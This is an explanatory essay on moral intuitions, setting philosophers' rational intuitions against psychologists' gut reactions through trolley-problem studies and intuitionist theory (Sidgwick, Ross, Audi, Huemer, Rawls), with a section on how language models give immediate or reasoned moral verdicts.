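# Rational moral intuitions and quick moral reactions in people and language models

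## Two meanings of "moral intuition"

A moral intuition, in the broadest sense, is a moral judgment or impression that a person has not reasoned their way to. Philosophers treat intuitions as evidence for or against moral theories, while psychologists study them as mental events whose causes they can investigate through experiments. The two disciplines often mean different things by the word, and the difference now also matters for language models, because people ask them for moral verdicts and can get one either immediately or after pages of written reasoning.

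The usual illustration is a pair of imaginary cases. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. A bystander can flip a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Footbridge, the trolley is also heading for five people, and the bystander is standing next to a large man on a bridge above the track. If the bystander pushes the man off, the trolley will kill him, but his body will stop it before it reaches the five. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several. Most people accept flipping the switch, but far fewer accept pushing the man, even though the number of deaths is the same.

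Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked website visitors about versions of both cases in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. In their version of Switch, a passenger on an out-of-control train turns it onto the side track, and 89% called this permissible. Only 11% said the same of shoving the man. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), a much larger web study with 70,000 participants, found the same ordering in every country, though the percentages differed. On average across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch and 51% in Footbridge.

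The gap between 11% and 51% is large, and the wording of the questions does not obviously explain it. Hauser and colleagues asked whether the shove was morally permissible, while Awad and colleagues asked what the man on the bridge should do, which is if anything more demanding. Differences between the samples may explain more. In the later study, three quarters of those who filled in an optional survey were men and three quarters were under 32. Awad and colleagues also cite other data in which acceptance of such sacrifices has risen over recent decades. The "common reaction" to the two cases is therefore best understood as accepting the sacrifice more readily in Switch than in Footbridge, since the share of people who accept it in either case depends on who is asked and when.

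Professional philosophers show the same split. In the survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 63.4% of respondents favoured switching and 13.3% opposed it, while 22.0% favoured pushing and 56.0% opposed it. The rest gave other answers. Many will have known the cases for years, so surprise is unlikely to explain their answers.

Discussions of Switch and Footbridge focus mostly on two differences. In Footbridge, the man's death is the means of saving the five, while in Switch, the death on the side track is a foreseen side effect. Also, only Footbridge requires the bystander to use force on somebody's body. Hauser and colleagues tried to isolate the first difference with another pair of cases, in both of which the agent only throws a switch. They found that 56% of participants called the act permissible when the harm to the one person was a means, compared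 with 72% when it was a side effect. These judgments roughly fit the principle of double effect, which holds that harm may be permissible as a side effect of a greater good where it would not be as a means to it. But when the researchers asked participants to justify their answers, most could not produce this principle or any other reason that would account for the pattern.

### How the matter looks, and how it feels

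Someone who says of Footbridge, "It seems wrong to push him," could have come to that view in two ways. She may have thought carefully about what the push would do to the man and how it would help the five, and found that it still seemed wrong. Or she may have pictured her hands on his back and recoiled, and the push seemed wrong to her at that moment, before she had thought much about the case.

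The first state is a *rational intuition*, a non-inferential state in which a moral proposition seems true to someone who understands and considers it. "Non-inferential" means that the person does not derive the proposition from other beliefs. The second is a *gut reaction*, a fast, automatic, usually emotional evaluation that a person has without being aware of how it was produced.

Philosophers in the intuitionist tradition use the first meaning. In the eighteenth century, Richard Price used "intuition" for the understanding's grasp of the nature of things. W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 that basic moral principles, like mathematical axioms, are evident to a mature person who attends to them. More recently, Robert Audi has tied intuition to an adequate understanding of what one believes, and Michael Huemer has described it as how things seem to a person who thinks about them. Psychologists tend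 to use the second meaning. In 2001, Jonathan Haidt defined a moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", with a feeling of good or bad attached and no awareness of the steps that led to it. The psychologist Joshua Greene uses "intuitive" for the quick, emotional processing that he believes produces the refusal to push.

In *Moral Intuition in Philosophy and Psychology*, Kauppinen (2012) considers the two usages different enough to need separate spellings. He writes "intuitions*" for beliefs produced by automatic, non-conscious processing and "intuitions" for what philosophers discuss.

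Much of the confusion comes from the word "immediate", which both psychologists and philosophers apply to intuitions. To a psychologist, it suggests speed. H. A. Prichard, an early twentieth-century intuitionist, used it differently. He compared our immediate apprehension of an obligation to seeing that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Understanding the figure is enough to recognise the truth, however long that understanding took. Kauppinen observes that philosophers generally use the word in this sense. For them, an intuition is immediate because its justification does not depend on another justified belief, and reaching it may take slow, effortful thought.

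Feeling does not cleanly separate the two states either. Price held that feelings may accompany the perception of right and wrong but are caused by it. On his view, a person is disturbed because they see that an act is wrong. A psychologist who follows Haidt would expect the disturbance to come first. But not all psychologists who call moral judgment intuitive think that emotion produces it. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) distinguishes two challenges to the older picture of moral judgment as conscious reasoning. One holds that judgment is rapid, automatic and unconscious, and the other that affect drives it. Hauser and colleagues draw on the first. They posit an unconscious appraisal of who caused what and with what intention, which emotion may or may not accompany.

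The woman who reflected and the woman who recoiled would therefore give the same answer on a questionnaire, as would a third respondent who has no impression of her own and is repeating what a teacher told her. Kauppinen, following the philosopher John Bengson, points out that survey answers alone do not show that respondents had an intuition in any sense that interests philosophers. A person's failure to give reasons is also hard to interpret. Psychologists tend to take it as a sign that the process behind the judgment was hidden from the person, which it may well have been, but an intuitionist would not expect the person to list premises anyway.

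### Why the difference matters

Researchers and philosophers have used findings about gut reactions to argue against relying on rational intuitions. In the best-known example, as Kauppinen reconstructs it, Greene argues that people judge pushing to be wrong because of emotional reactions to morally unimportant things, such as whether the harm requires personal force, and that moral theories resting on such verdicts therefore lose their support. This is a debunking argument, meaning one that claims a belief loses its justification because of how it was caused. It is a serious problem for intuitionists if the states in Greene's experiments are the ones they appeal to. Otherwise, the experiments may have little bearing on intuitionism, even if they are sound psychology.

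In *Intuitionism in Ethics*, a survey of the field, Bedke argues for the second possibility. He cites a later definition by Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund, in which a moral intuition is an evaluative feeling such as liking or disliking, and remarks that this does not sound like what intuitionists describe. A feeling of dislike need not present any proposition as true. He also notes that a category of everything quick and automatic would include hunches and impulses, which no intuitionist offers as evidence.

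Intuitionists can also misuse this distinction. If they answer every unfavorable experiment with "those were not real intuitions," they protect their view by making it untestable. The reply has force only if they can identify which judgments are rational intuitions independently of the experiment's results.

The labels also shouldn't imply that one kind of intuition is reliable and the other isn't. "Gut reaction" sounds like a criticism, but an automatic process can be reliable. Kauppinen gives the example of understanding speech. A fluent speaker grasps an ordinary English sentence instantly, by processing she cannot observe or control, and she is nearly always right about what it means. Intuitionists themselves compare intuition with perception, which implies that intuitions can mislead, since a stick in water looks bent even to a careful observer.

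### Deontological and consequentialist judgments

Much of the research sorts answers to sacrificial dilemmas into two categories. One is deontological judgments, which are verdicts that people would most naturally defend by appealing to duties and rights. The standard example is "Do not push him, because he has a right not to be killed for other people's benefit."

A consequentialist judgment is a verdict that a person would most naturally defend by appealing to outcomes, such as "Push him, because one death is better than five." Many psychologists call such judgments "utilitarian", after the best-known consequentialist theory.

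The labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" describe answers here. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, caution that an answer consistent with utilitarian or deontological principles does not show that the person gave it because of those principles. Someone might approve of the push because they don't care about the man. A respondent who accepts Switch and refuses Footbridge, as very many do, has given one answer of each kind without necessarily holding either theory. The labels also match the philosophy only roughly, since some deontological rules permit the killing in Switch.

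### How a language model arrives at a verdict

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these numbers, each layer using arithmetic that involves a large set of stored numbers, the model's weights. One run through the whole stack, called a *forward pass*, produces a probability for each possible next token. Software then selects a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

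If a researcher gives a model the Footbridge case and asks for "yes" or "no", a single forward pass produces something like an answer. It might assign a probability of 70% to "no", 20% to "yes", and the rest to other tokens. The researcher can read these probabilities before the model writes anything.

Developers set a model's weights by training. In the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of mostly human writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the actual next token more probable. This writing contains many moral opinions, some carefully considered and many written quickly. In a later stage, people compare or grade the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights again to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Developers often train a second model to predict the human grades and use it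 for most of the grading. Human moral judgment therefore influences the model through both text that people wrote for their own purposes and ratings collected for training.

A model can also write intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. For example, it may list who would die under each option, or raise an objection and reply to it. This text affects the answer because each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own writing, and because each token written requires another forward pass, which adds computation. An *immediate verdict* is a moral answer that a model gives before writing any reasoning, and a *reasoned verdict* is one it gives after a chain of thought.

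Developers have trained many recent models to write long chains of thought, and a number of these models have a setting that turns this reasoning on or off or adjusts its amount. A researcher can therefore give the same dilemma to the same weights with and without reasoning. If a company sells its reasoning model and its quick model as separate products, the two may also differ in training, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of reasoning. Even with reasoning turned off, a model may explain itself at length before it commits to an answer, and its verdict is then not immediate in the sense used here.

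Researchers can also examine the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer produces during the forward pass. To test whether activations carry information about, for example, whether a described action involves harm, a researcher runs many labelled descriptions through the model and records the activations *h* at one layer. She then fits a *linear probe*, which consists of a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* chosen so that *w·h + b* is positive for the harmful actions and negative for the harmless ones. If the probe also correctly sorts descriptions not used in the fitting, the activations carry information that separates the two groups, and a weighted sum can extract it. That information might still concern something other than harm, such as the presence of violent words, and a successful probe does not show that the model uses it to reach its answer.

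*Steering* addresses that last point. The researcher changes the activations partway through the pass, typically by replacing *h* with *h + αv*, and then lets the pass continue. Here *v* is a chosen direction and *α* sets the size of the change. One common choice of *v* is the average activation for the harmful descriptions minus the average for the harmless ones. If verdicts shift in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence on them. The researcher still has to check that the change didn't just garble the output, because a large enough change in almost any direction will garble it.

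### The questions

The first questions about human judgment are what makes a mental state a rational intuition, and whether any test can tell it from a gut reaction for which a person has since found reasons. Two further questions are empirical. Do people's fast judgments tend to be deontological and their slow ones consequentialist, as Greene's work suggests, and does reflection free a judgment from the influence of wording and order? The last question is whether knowing where a moral judgment comes from, if psychologists could establish it, would bear on whether anyone is justified in holding it.

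Some of this carries over to language models, and some of it may not. Does a model's immediate verdict resemble a gut reaction in any way other than coming first? What changes when the model reasons before it answers, and is the result any closer to what Ross or Huemer meant by an intuition? Developers who collect people's moral judgments as training data also have to choose between recording what someone says within seconds and what the same person says after discussing and reconsidering the question, and they need a reason for their choice.

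## What intuitionists mean by an intuition

Intuitionists have two main accounts of rational intuition. One holds that the propositions people can know by intuition are self-evident. The other focuses on the person's state of mind, which its defenders call an intellectual seeming. A philosopher can accept both, but the two accounts explain the justification of a moral belief differently and face different objections.

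### Self-evident propositions

In everyday speech, "self-evident" means too obvious to need saying. Philosophers use the term more narrowly. On Robert Audi's definition, which Bedke treats as the standard one, a self-evident proposition is a truth that meets two conditions:

- Adequately understanding it is enough to justify a person in believing it.
- A person who believes it on the basis of that understanding knows it.

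Russ Shafer-Landau similarly defines *p* as self-evident if "adequately understanding and attentively considering just p is sufficient to justify believing that p". The word "just" means that the person needs no other proposition as a premise. His definition adds attention and, unlike Audi's, does not include truth.

Adequate understanding also requires more than being able to read the sentence. *The Seeming Account of Self-Evidence* (Dabbagh, 2018) explains that, on Audi's view, the person must be able to apply the proposition to a wide range of cases, recognise where it does not apply, and see some of what follows from it.

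A self-evident proposition need not be obvious. Audi's example is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. This may sound impossible until one thinks of a woman carrying an embryo made from her daughter's egg. Thinking through what the proposition involves is enough to see that it is true, without looking for actual cases.

But many obvious truths are not self-evident. Everyone knows from experience that a heavy object falls when dropped. Bedke takes a moral example from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, the claim that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Someone who had never heard what smoking does to the body could fully understand this claim and have no justification for believing it.

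The moral propositions that intuitionists usually call self-evident are general. Ross listed seven duties: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming others. He called them *prima facie* duties, meaning that each counts for or against an act but other duties can outweigh it. He thought that when these duties conflict, it is not self-evident what a person should do, and she has to use judgment. Audi, in *Intuition, inference, and rational disagreement in ethics*, similarly says that intuitionists typically regard basic principles as self-evident but not judgments about single cases. Prichard may have disagreed. On the view that Ross and Audi share, "It is wrong to push the man in Footbridge" is not self-evident, although "The fact that the push would kill him counts against it" may be.

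### Why some moral truths would be self-evident

The main objection to this account is that it is unclear how understanding a claim could be enough to recognise that it is true. The grandmother example is plausibly *analytic*, meaning true in virtue of what its words mean, like "A vixen is female", so it is not surprising that understanding it is enough. Ross's principles, however, appear to be *synthetic*, meaning that their truth depends on more than the meanings of the words. People need evidence for most synthetic truths, including the one about smoking, so intuitionists have to explain which ones are exceptions, and why.

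Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, self-evidence, and understanding*, doubts that there are any exceptions of this kind. He argues that whatever justifies belief in a synthetic proposition must make that proposition more probable, and that a person's understanding of a proposition does not usually make it more probable. He also points out that "because I understand it" would be an odd answer to the question of why someone believes a self-evident proposition.

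Audi answers that adequate understanding puts a person in touch with what makes the proposition true, in particular its concepts and the relations between them. For example, if burning someone with a red-hot poker would cause him excruciating pain, Audi thinks that is a moral reason not to do it. He thinks a person can see this by reflecting on the concept of a moral reason, which contains the avoidance of causing pain, but he denies that this containment makes the proposition analytic.

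Bedke objects that if concepts were tied in this way, too many people would count as conceptually incompetent. Somebody could have the relevant concepts, reflect carefully and still reject an intuition that intuitionists favour. She might be wrong, but her mistake would be unlike denying that vixens are female. Stratton-Lake makes a similar point about Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, who rejected certain deontological principles but showed no sign of misunderstanding them.

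In work from 2023 and 2024 that Bedke summarises, John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau revive Price's idea that the understanding can grasp the nature of things. In what they call *Pricean reflection*, a person considers a type of act and comes to see what is essential to it. They hold, for example, that it is part of the essence of protecting one's children from lethal danger that there is strong moral reason to do it.

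If they are right, the self-evident synthetic truths could be those that describe the essence of something. A person who denied one would have missed a fact about the act but could still be a perfectly competent speaker. This seems a better reply to Bedke's objection than Audi's, but it makes another problem more pressing. People can apprehend only what is true, but someone who merely seems to see that an act is essentially wrong may be unable to tell her state from real apprehension, and reflecting harder may not help her.

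### Intellectual seemings

Stratton-Lake prefers to say that the intuition itself justifies the belief. He follows George Bealer, who takes an intuition to be an intellectual seeming, a state in which a proposition appears true to someone, much as a wall appears green. When someone is asked why they believe that agony is bad, "because it seems bad" is a much more natural answer. Stratton-Lake still thinks that understanding is necessary, because it brings the proposition clearly to mind. But he concludes that if seemings justify beliefs, intuitionists can stop talking about self-evidence.

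Michael Huemer gives a similar definition in *Ethical Intuitionism*, quoted in a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Someone has an intuition that *p* when thinking about *p* makes it seem to them that *p*, and the seeming does not depend on inference from other beliefs. Perception, memory and introspection also produce seemings, but these are not intuitions. Huemer allows intuitions about general claims, such as "Enjoyment is better than suffering", and about particular cases. His account therefore covers verdicts on Switch and Footbridge, which Ross and Audi would not call self-evident.

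Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, calls an intuition a "presentation", partly because people say "it seems to me" about many other things. He contrasts it with belief. Someone who has memorised that the square root of 2209 is 47 may believe it without its striking her as true when she considers it. In a contrasting example, which Bengson adapts from a true story, the mathematician Ramanujan hails a taxi numbered 1729 and immediately sees that this is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. Readers of the story come to believe this too, but few of them have Ramanujan's intuition.

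The opposite can also happen, so that a person has an intuition without the belief. The usual comparison is with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have small fins at their ends. The fins point outwards on one line and inwards on the other, and this makes the lines look unequal. A person who has measured them believes that they are equal, but they go on looking unequal. Stratton-Lake reports a mathematical case of his own. It seems to him that there are more natural numbers than even numbers, though he knows that this is false. (Every natural number can be paired with its double, and no even number is left over.)

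The same thing happens in ethics. The standard example is the *transplant case*, in which a surgeon could kill a healthy patient who has not consented and use his organs to save five others. An act consequentialist holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome, so she believes that killing the patient is right if it would have the best outcome, but it may still seem wrong to her. An earlier encyclopedia entry on intuitionism, since replaced by Bedke's, suggests that many act consequentialists are in this position. That is a plausible guess rather than a survey result, but even one such person is a problem for the view that intuitions are a kind of belief, because she would have to believe both that the killing is wrong and that it is not. If her intuition is a seeming, she has no contradictory beliefs, just as the person looking at the lines has none.

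The reviewer of Huemer's book, who is also an intuitionist, is unconvinced that intellectual seemings are a separate state. He thinks that in mathematics and morality, "It seems that *p*" just reports an inclination to believe *p*, since there is no particular way that a true sum looks. His evidence is that we would withdraw "It seems correct" if we learned that a calculation was wrong.

That is probably true of most calculations, but it does not fit the case of the even numbers, where Stratton-Lake still says that the false claim seems true. Bengson also argues that someone can be inclined to believe a claim that does not seem true to him. He imagines a scientist who knows that the evidence has refuted his theory but still feels drawn to it because it is precious to him. The theory no longer seems true to him, so his inclination to believe it is not an intuition. Even so, people have only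 introspection to tell an intellectual seeming from a stubborn inclination, and the reviewer is right that the difference is harder to notice here than in vision. Some philosophers, including Kauppinen, think that emotions supply many moral seemings.

### Why an intuition can take time

Neither account requires an intuition to be quick, and the maturity that Ross asked for presumably takes years to reach. Bealer gives an example from logic that takes less time. According to one of De Morgan's laws, "A and B are not both true" is equivalent to "Either A is false or B is false." On a first reading, the law may seem neither true nor false. After a few moments' thought, Bealer says, it suddenly seems true. Bengson adds that intuitions, like perceptions, tend to be clearer when a person has time and is not distracted.

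Audi allows for slow intuitions by distinguishing "hard" from "soft" self-evidence. If a proposition has hard self-evidence, people understand it without reflection and cannot help believing it once they understand it. Its justification also cannot be defeated, and nothing else is better justified. Soft self-evidence has none of these features. Audi puts Ross's principles towards the soft end, so he can say that an intelligent person may understand one of them and still not believe it.

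Audi also distinguishes two ways of arriving at a judgment after thinking. A *conclusion of inference* rests on premises that the person treats as evidence. For example, a reader may conclude that a letter is a forgery because its date is wrong and the signature doesn't match. A *conclusion of reflection* comes from considering something as a whole. It can take just as long to reach, but it isn't inferred from premises. After reading a letter several times, a reader may judge that its writer is resentful without deriving this from any particular sentence. Audi describes such a conclusion as "a kind of wrapping up of the question".

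The duty to keep promises shows how this might work in ethics. Suppose someone reads, "The fact that you promised to do something is a reason to do it." At first it may not seem true to her, because she thinks of a promise to help with a robbery, and of promises so trivial that nobody would care if they were broken. She then notices that she has been reading the sentence as "You must always keep your promises." The actual claim is weaker, since it allows other reasons to outweigh the promise.

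Next, she tries it on a case that Bedke uses to explain Ross. She has promised to help a friend move flat, but she could do slightly more good by spending the afternoon on something else. The promise still seems to her to count. She wonders whether this is only because her friend would be upset or would stop trusting her, so she imagines that the friend has forgotten the promise and will never find out. The promise still seems to count for something, though perhaps for less. When she goes back to the general sentence, it seems true, and it still seems true the next day.

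She has reasoned a good deal by drawing out consequences of the proposition, rejecting a misreading and comparing cases. Dabbagh points out that a person may need to draw inferences *from* a proposition to understand it, and that this does not make her belief in it inferential. Ross believed that people come to see the truth of a general principle through particular cases in roughly this way. If she had instead argued that promises counted in two cases and therefore probably count in all of them, she would have inferred her conclusion, and it would not have been very secure.

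This difference may not be real. A reviewer of Audi's *The Good in the Right* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Audi never makes clear what a premise is. If a premise is whatever serves as evidence for a conclusion, then the "view of the whole" a person gains by reflection seems to be a premise too, and all the conclusions are inferential.

Stratton-Lake's account of seemings offers a way to answer this. Someone who believes that a cup is blue because it looks blue has evidence for her belief, but she has not inferred it from a further belief about how the cup looks. Her evidence is an experience, so it is not a premise, which would have to be something she believes. If the principle about promises comes to seem true to her after reflection, that seeming can support her belief in the same way. Audi may not be able to use this answer in every case, since he has usually treated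 intuitions as beliefs, though Stratton-Lake notes that he now accepts intuitive seemings too.

### Whether every seeming justifies a belief

Huemer connects seemings with justification through a principle he calls *phenomenal conservatism*. In Bedke's formulation, it comes to this:

> For any proposition *p*, if it seems to a person that *p*, and she believes *p* on that basis, then her belief has some justification, which other considerations can defeat.

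Justification that can be lost in this way is *defeasible*. A person can lose it when stronger reasons outweigh it. The consequentialist may accept that the apparent wrongness of the killing in the transplant case gives her some reason to believe it is wrong, but think the case for her theory is stronger. A person can also lose it by learning that the seeming is unreliable. Stratton-Lake imagines someone who discovers that she has taken a drug that makes false moral propositions seem true and true ones seem false. Her moral seemings then give her no reason to believe what seems true, and instead give her reason to believe the opposite.

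Many philosophers find the principle too generous. It does not require seemings to be reliable, so a person deceived by a demon about everything would still have justified beliefs. It also applies to seemings that come from prejudice, as long as the person has no reason to doubt them.

Huemer replies that all judgments ultimately rest on how things seem, including his critics' own premises. Someone who refuses to trust any seeming until she has independent support for it will end up a sceptic about everything. Fullmer (2023), in *Moral Realists and the Problem of Moral Knowledge*, answers that people can distrust one kind of seeming without distrusting the rest. If you remember wearing a blue shirt yesterday and a photograph shows you in a green one, you trust your eyes over your memory. Fullmer thinks moral seemings deserve similar suspicion, because bias and culture affect them more than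 they affect judgments about apples or straight lines, and because we can check them only against other moral seemings.

This is a good reply to the threat of general scepticism, but it is a weaker objection to phenomenal conservatism than Fullmer supposes. His own rule is that we should believe our moral intuitions only if we have no good reason to think them unreliable. Huemer can accept that rule, because he already allows such reasons to defeat a seeming. They disagree about how many moral seemings such reasons defeat.

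Another case, which Stratton-Lake borrows from the philosopher Peter Markie, does challenge the principle itself. A person considers a proposition that she understands poorly, and it does not seem true to her. Surgeons then give her a brain implant that makes it seem true without improving her understanding. Stratton-Lake thinks that she is no better justified than before. He concludes that a seeming provides its usual justification only when the person's understanding of the proposition helps to explain why it seems true to her. This principle is narrower than Huemer's. If the claim that we have a duty to keep promises seems true to someone only because adults repeated it to her as a child, the seeming may give her little justification, however vivid it is.

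## Tests for telling an intuition from a mere reaction

How obviously true a moral claim seems to someone does not tell her whether she has a rational intuition. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), dealt with this problem in more detail than most later intuitionists. Sidgwick was a Victorian utilitarian who thought that ethics had to rest on intuitions, and he listed four things that people often mistake for them:

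- a blind impulse to act in a certain way
- a vague feeling in favour of acting in a certain way
- a conclusion from quick, half-conscious reasoning
- a common opinion that seems self-evident because it is familiar

The impulse and the vague feeling are close to what psychologists now call gut reactions. Taking half-conscious reasoning for an intuition is a different mistake. Suppose someone hears that a minister's brother has won a government contract and immediately thinks the minister acted wrongly. She has probably assumed that he favoured his brother, and if he didn't, her judgment loses its support.

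Sidgwick uses etiquette as an example of familiar opinion. People often see at a glance what is polite, as clearly as they see what is right, and it takes some thought to realise that custom is the final authority on politeness. He suspected that his own moral code contained rules of the same sort.

He also used "intuition" without implying that the intuition was true. A person therefore has to find out both whether she is having an intuition and whether she should trust it.

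### Sidgwick's four conditions

Sidgwick gave four conditions that an apparently self-evident proposition must meet to be as certain as possible. He thought the premises of any serious ethical argument should at least come close to meeting them.

The proposition must be clear and precise. This excludes claims that people accept only because they are vague. Nearly everyone agrees that we ought to speak the truth, but people disagree about a lawyer's speech in court or a lie told to a robber.

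A person must also confirm by careful reflection that the proposition is self-evident, which is meant to exclude impulses, feelings and familiar opinions. Sidgwick warned that any strong sentiment "is apt to transform itself into the semblance of an intuition". One of his remedies is to ask whether any similar person in similar circumstances ought to do the same. A man who wants to keep a wallet he has found may think he is entitled to it until he imagines a stranger keeping his. Sidgwick thought this question would miss some errors, because conscientious people often disagree even though each would be happy for everyone to follow the rule he acts on.

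The propositions that a person accepts as self-evident must be consistent with each other. If two conflict, at least one is false or needs qualifying. But the qualified version may no longer seem self-evident, as when "Keep your promises" is given exceptions for fraud, duress and changed circumstances.

Finally, other people who are equally likely to be right must not deny the proposition. If you deny it and I have no more reason to suspect a mistake in your mind than in mine, I cannot remain certain. This condition is meant to catch errors that a person can't detect by examining her own thoughts. But Sidgwick did not think that agreement makes a proposition self-evident, and someone who believes a claim only because everybody else does has no intuition of its truth.

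Of these conditions, only careful reflection helps much in deciding whether someone is having an intuition. The others mostly help in deciding whether to trust it. Two people may have clear, carefully examined intuitions that contradict each other. At least one of the intuitions is wrong, but that doesn't make either one a gut reaction.

Sidgwick concluded that the rules of ordinary morality generally fail his conditions. People accept the rules while they are vague but stop agreeing once somebody makes them precise. He kept a few very abstract principles, including that one person's good matters no more than another's and that a rational being should aim at the good generally. From these and some claims about what is good, he argued for utilitarianism. On a reading that Skorupski (2001) discusses, he denied only that intuition alone could make ordinary morality clear and precise, not that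 ordinary morality contains knowledge.

### Conditions on the person and the circumstances

Ross trusted ordinary morality more. As Bedke reports, Ross wrote that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics". This is a condition on the person making the judgment, but "thoughtful and well-educated" is not very specific.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, was more exact in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He described a competent moral judge as someone of at least normal intelligence who knows ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case. She looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change her mind, and tries to allow for her prejudices. She can imagine each of the competing interests as if it were her own. Rawls left her moral principles out of this description because he wanted to test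 principles against the judgments of such people. The test would have been circular if he had defined a competent judge as someone who accepts the right principles.

A competent judge may still judge badly when she is afraid or knows too little, so Rawls added conditions that her verdict must meet to count as a *considered judgment*:

- She does not stand to suffer or gain from her decision.
- The case is a real conflict of interests.
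- She has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
- She feels certain of her verdict.
- Competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times.
- She has not reached it by systematically applying ethical principles.

Rawls called verdicts that meet the last condition "intuitive", but explained that he did not mean "impulsive", since they may follow a long inquiry. Requiring a real conflict would exclude verdicts on Switch and Footbridge. In a later, shorter list in *A Theory of Justice*, which Edward (2022) quotes in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*, Rawls suggests setting aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain.

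A considered judgment does not have to be a rational intuition. Rawls thought his method did not depend on whether such judgments came from an intuition of moral facts or from emotional attitudes. If somebody recoiled from a real case resembling Footbridge, inquired into it calmly and still recoiled, her verdict could count as a considered judgment even if only the feeling had produced it. A frightened person can also have a rational intuition, although her fear may be a reason not to rely on the intuition.

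Conditions on the person and the circumstances therefore cannot replace conditions on the mental state itself. To apply conditions on the mental state, the person has to ask whether a proposition seems true to her or whether she merely dislikes something. She also has to ask whether the proposition would still seem true without some assumption she has been relying on, and whether it keeps seeming true while she attends to it. She can answer these questions only by introspection, which Sidgwick knew to be fallible.

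### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls used considered judgments as the starting point of a method he called *reflective equilibrium*. A person looks for principles that account for her considered judgments. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one of them, and continues until they all fit together. By 1974, as Kauppinen notes, Rawls had included considered judgments at every level of generality, from verdicts on particular situations to abstract principles. Each has some initial credibility, but she may have to give up any of them. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also tries to make her judgments and principles fit with what she knows about psychology and society.

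Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, adapts a well-known probability puzzle to show how scrutiny can eliminate an impression. Suppose you know only that Lenman belongs to a ramblers' association. You may think it more probable that he is a philosopher who goes for regular country walks than that he is a philosopher. But every philosopher who goes for country walks is a philosopher, so the first description can't be more probable than the second. Most people would withdraw the judgment after a short lesson in probability. Lenman says an intuition has much weight in reflective equilibrium only if it survives this sort of criticism.

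Rawls's condition about personal gain has caused more trouble. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath consider the judgment that a person of colour should not receive less consideration because of their colour. When a person of colour makes this judgment, it is very much in her interest, so Rawls's condition seems to exclude it. Kelly and McGrath think excluding it would be a mistake, because she is justified in believing it and should use it to test principles.

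Edward replies that she can use other judgments instead, such as that a university should not fire someone for being short when height is irrelevant to the job. Principles that account for enough of these judgments would also forbid racial discrimination. That may well be true, but it does not answer the objection, since she still has to ignore something she is justified in believing. A better test is whether her interest explains her belief. Many people who have nothing to gain agree with her, which is some evidence that it doesn't.

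### Huemer's revisionary intuitionism

A calm, well-informed and disinterested person can still share a bias with everyone around her. Huemer therefore pays more attention to what might have produced an intuition. *Revisionary Intuitionism*, a summary of his 2008 article of the same name, discusses four sources of distortion: culture, evolution, self-interest and strong emotion. He thinks evolution may have given us the intuition that we have special obligations to our own children, whether or not we do. He also distrusts judgments about abortion by people who are very emotional about it.

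These sources affect some intuitions much more than others, so he does not conclude that all intuitions are unreliable. He expects biased intuitions to conflict with each other and with unbiased ones. If a group of intuitions fit together and there is no particular reason to doubt them, he thinks they are probably mostly correct.

Huemer considers formal intuitions especially reliable. These constrain how evaluations relate to each other without evaluating any particular thing. For example, two things that are the same in every relevant descriptive respect are equally good. It is hard to imagine a culture or a self-interested person inventing this principle. Sidgwick also thought that abstract claims were less vulnerable to personal interests and habitual sympathies. But according to Bedke, Huemer recognises that an abstract claim may seem true because it fits the examples that come to mind,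 even though it fails in others.

The view is "revisionary" because trusting formal intuitions over others could overturn much of common-sense morality. Huemer thinks this is the best way to argue for utilitarianism, but he does not accept the argument, partly because of the transplant case.

### Three cases

The methods give different results even for a principle as abstract as the transitivity of "better than":

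> Whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C.

The intuition that "better than" is transitive is clear, unemotional and of no obvious benefit to anyone, so Huemer trusts it. Rawls's 1951 definition of considered judgments excludes it because it covers only verdicts on actual disputes, but his later version of reflective equilibrium includes it. Sidgwick's condition about disagreement is harder to satisfy, because a few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have argued against transitivity. They might say that people overgeneralise from relations like "taller than", which is transitive because height is a single scale, while goodness may not be.

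The next case comes from an argument that Peter Singer published in 1972. In Bedke's version, you can save a child from drowning in a pond, but cleaning your shoes will cost you $5. You can also save a child on the other side of the world by giving $5 to charity. Many people think it is wrong to leave the child in the pond but permissible not to donate. They also think that physical distance does not matter in itself.

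These judgments conflict only if there is no morally important difference between the two cases. In Huemer's account, Singer and the philosopher Peter Unger argue that the only difference is how conspicuous the child is, because they find no other plausible one. Someone might reply that thousands of other people could donate, but nobody else is at the pond. If that difference matters, she can keep all three judgments.

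If she finds no such difference, Sidgwick's consistency condition requires her to change something but doesn't specify what. Huemer's list counts most heavily against the judgment that it is permissible not to donate, because that judgment lets people keep their money and evolution could explain it. Rawls's condition about personal gain also excludes this judgment when a potential donor makes it, but it equally excludes the opposite judgment when someone who needs the money makes it.

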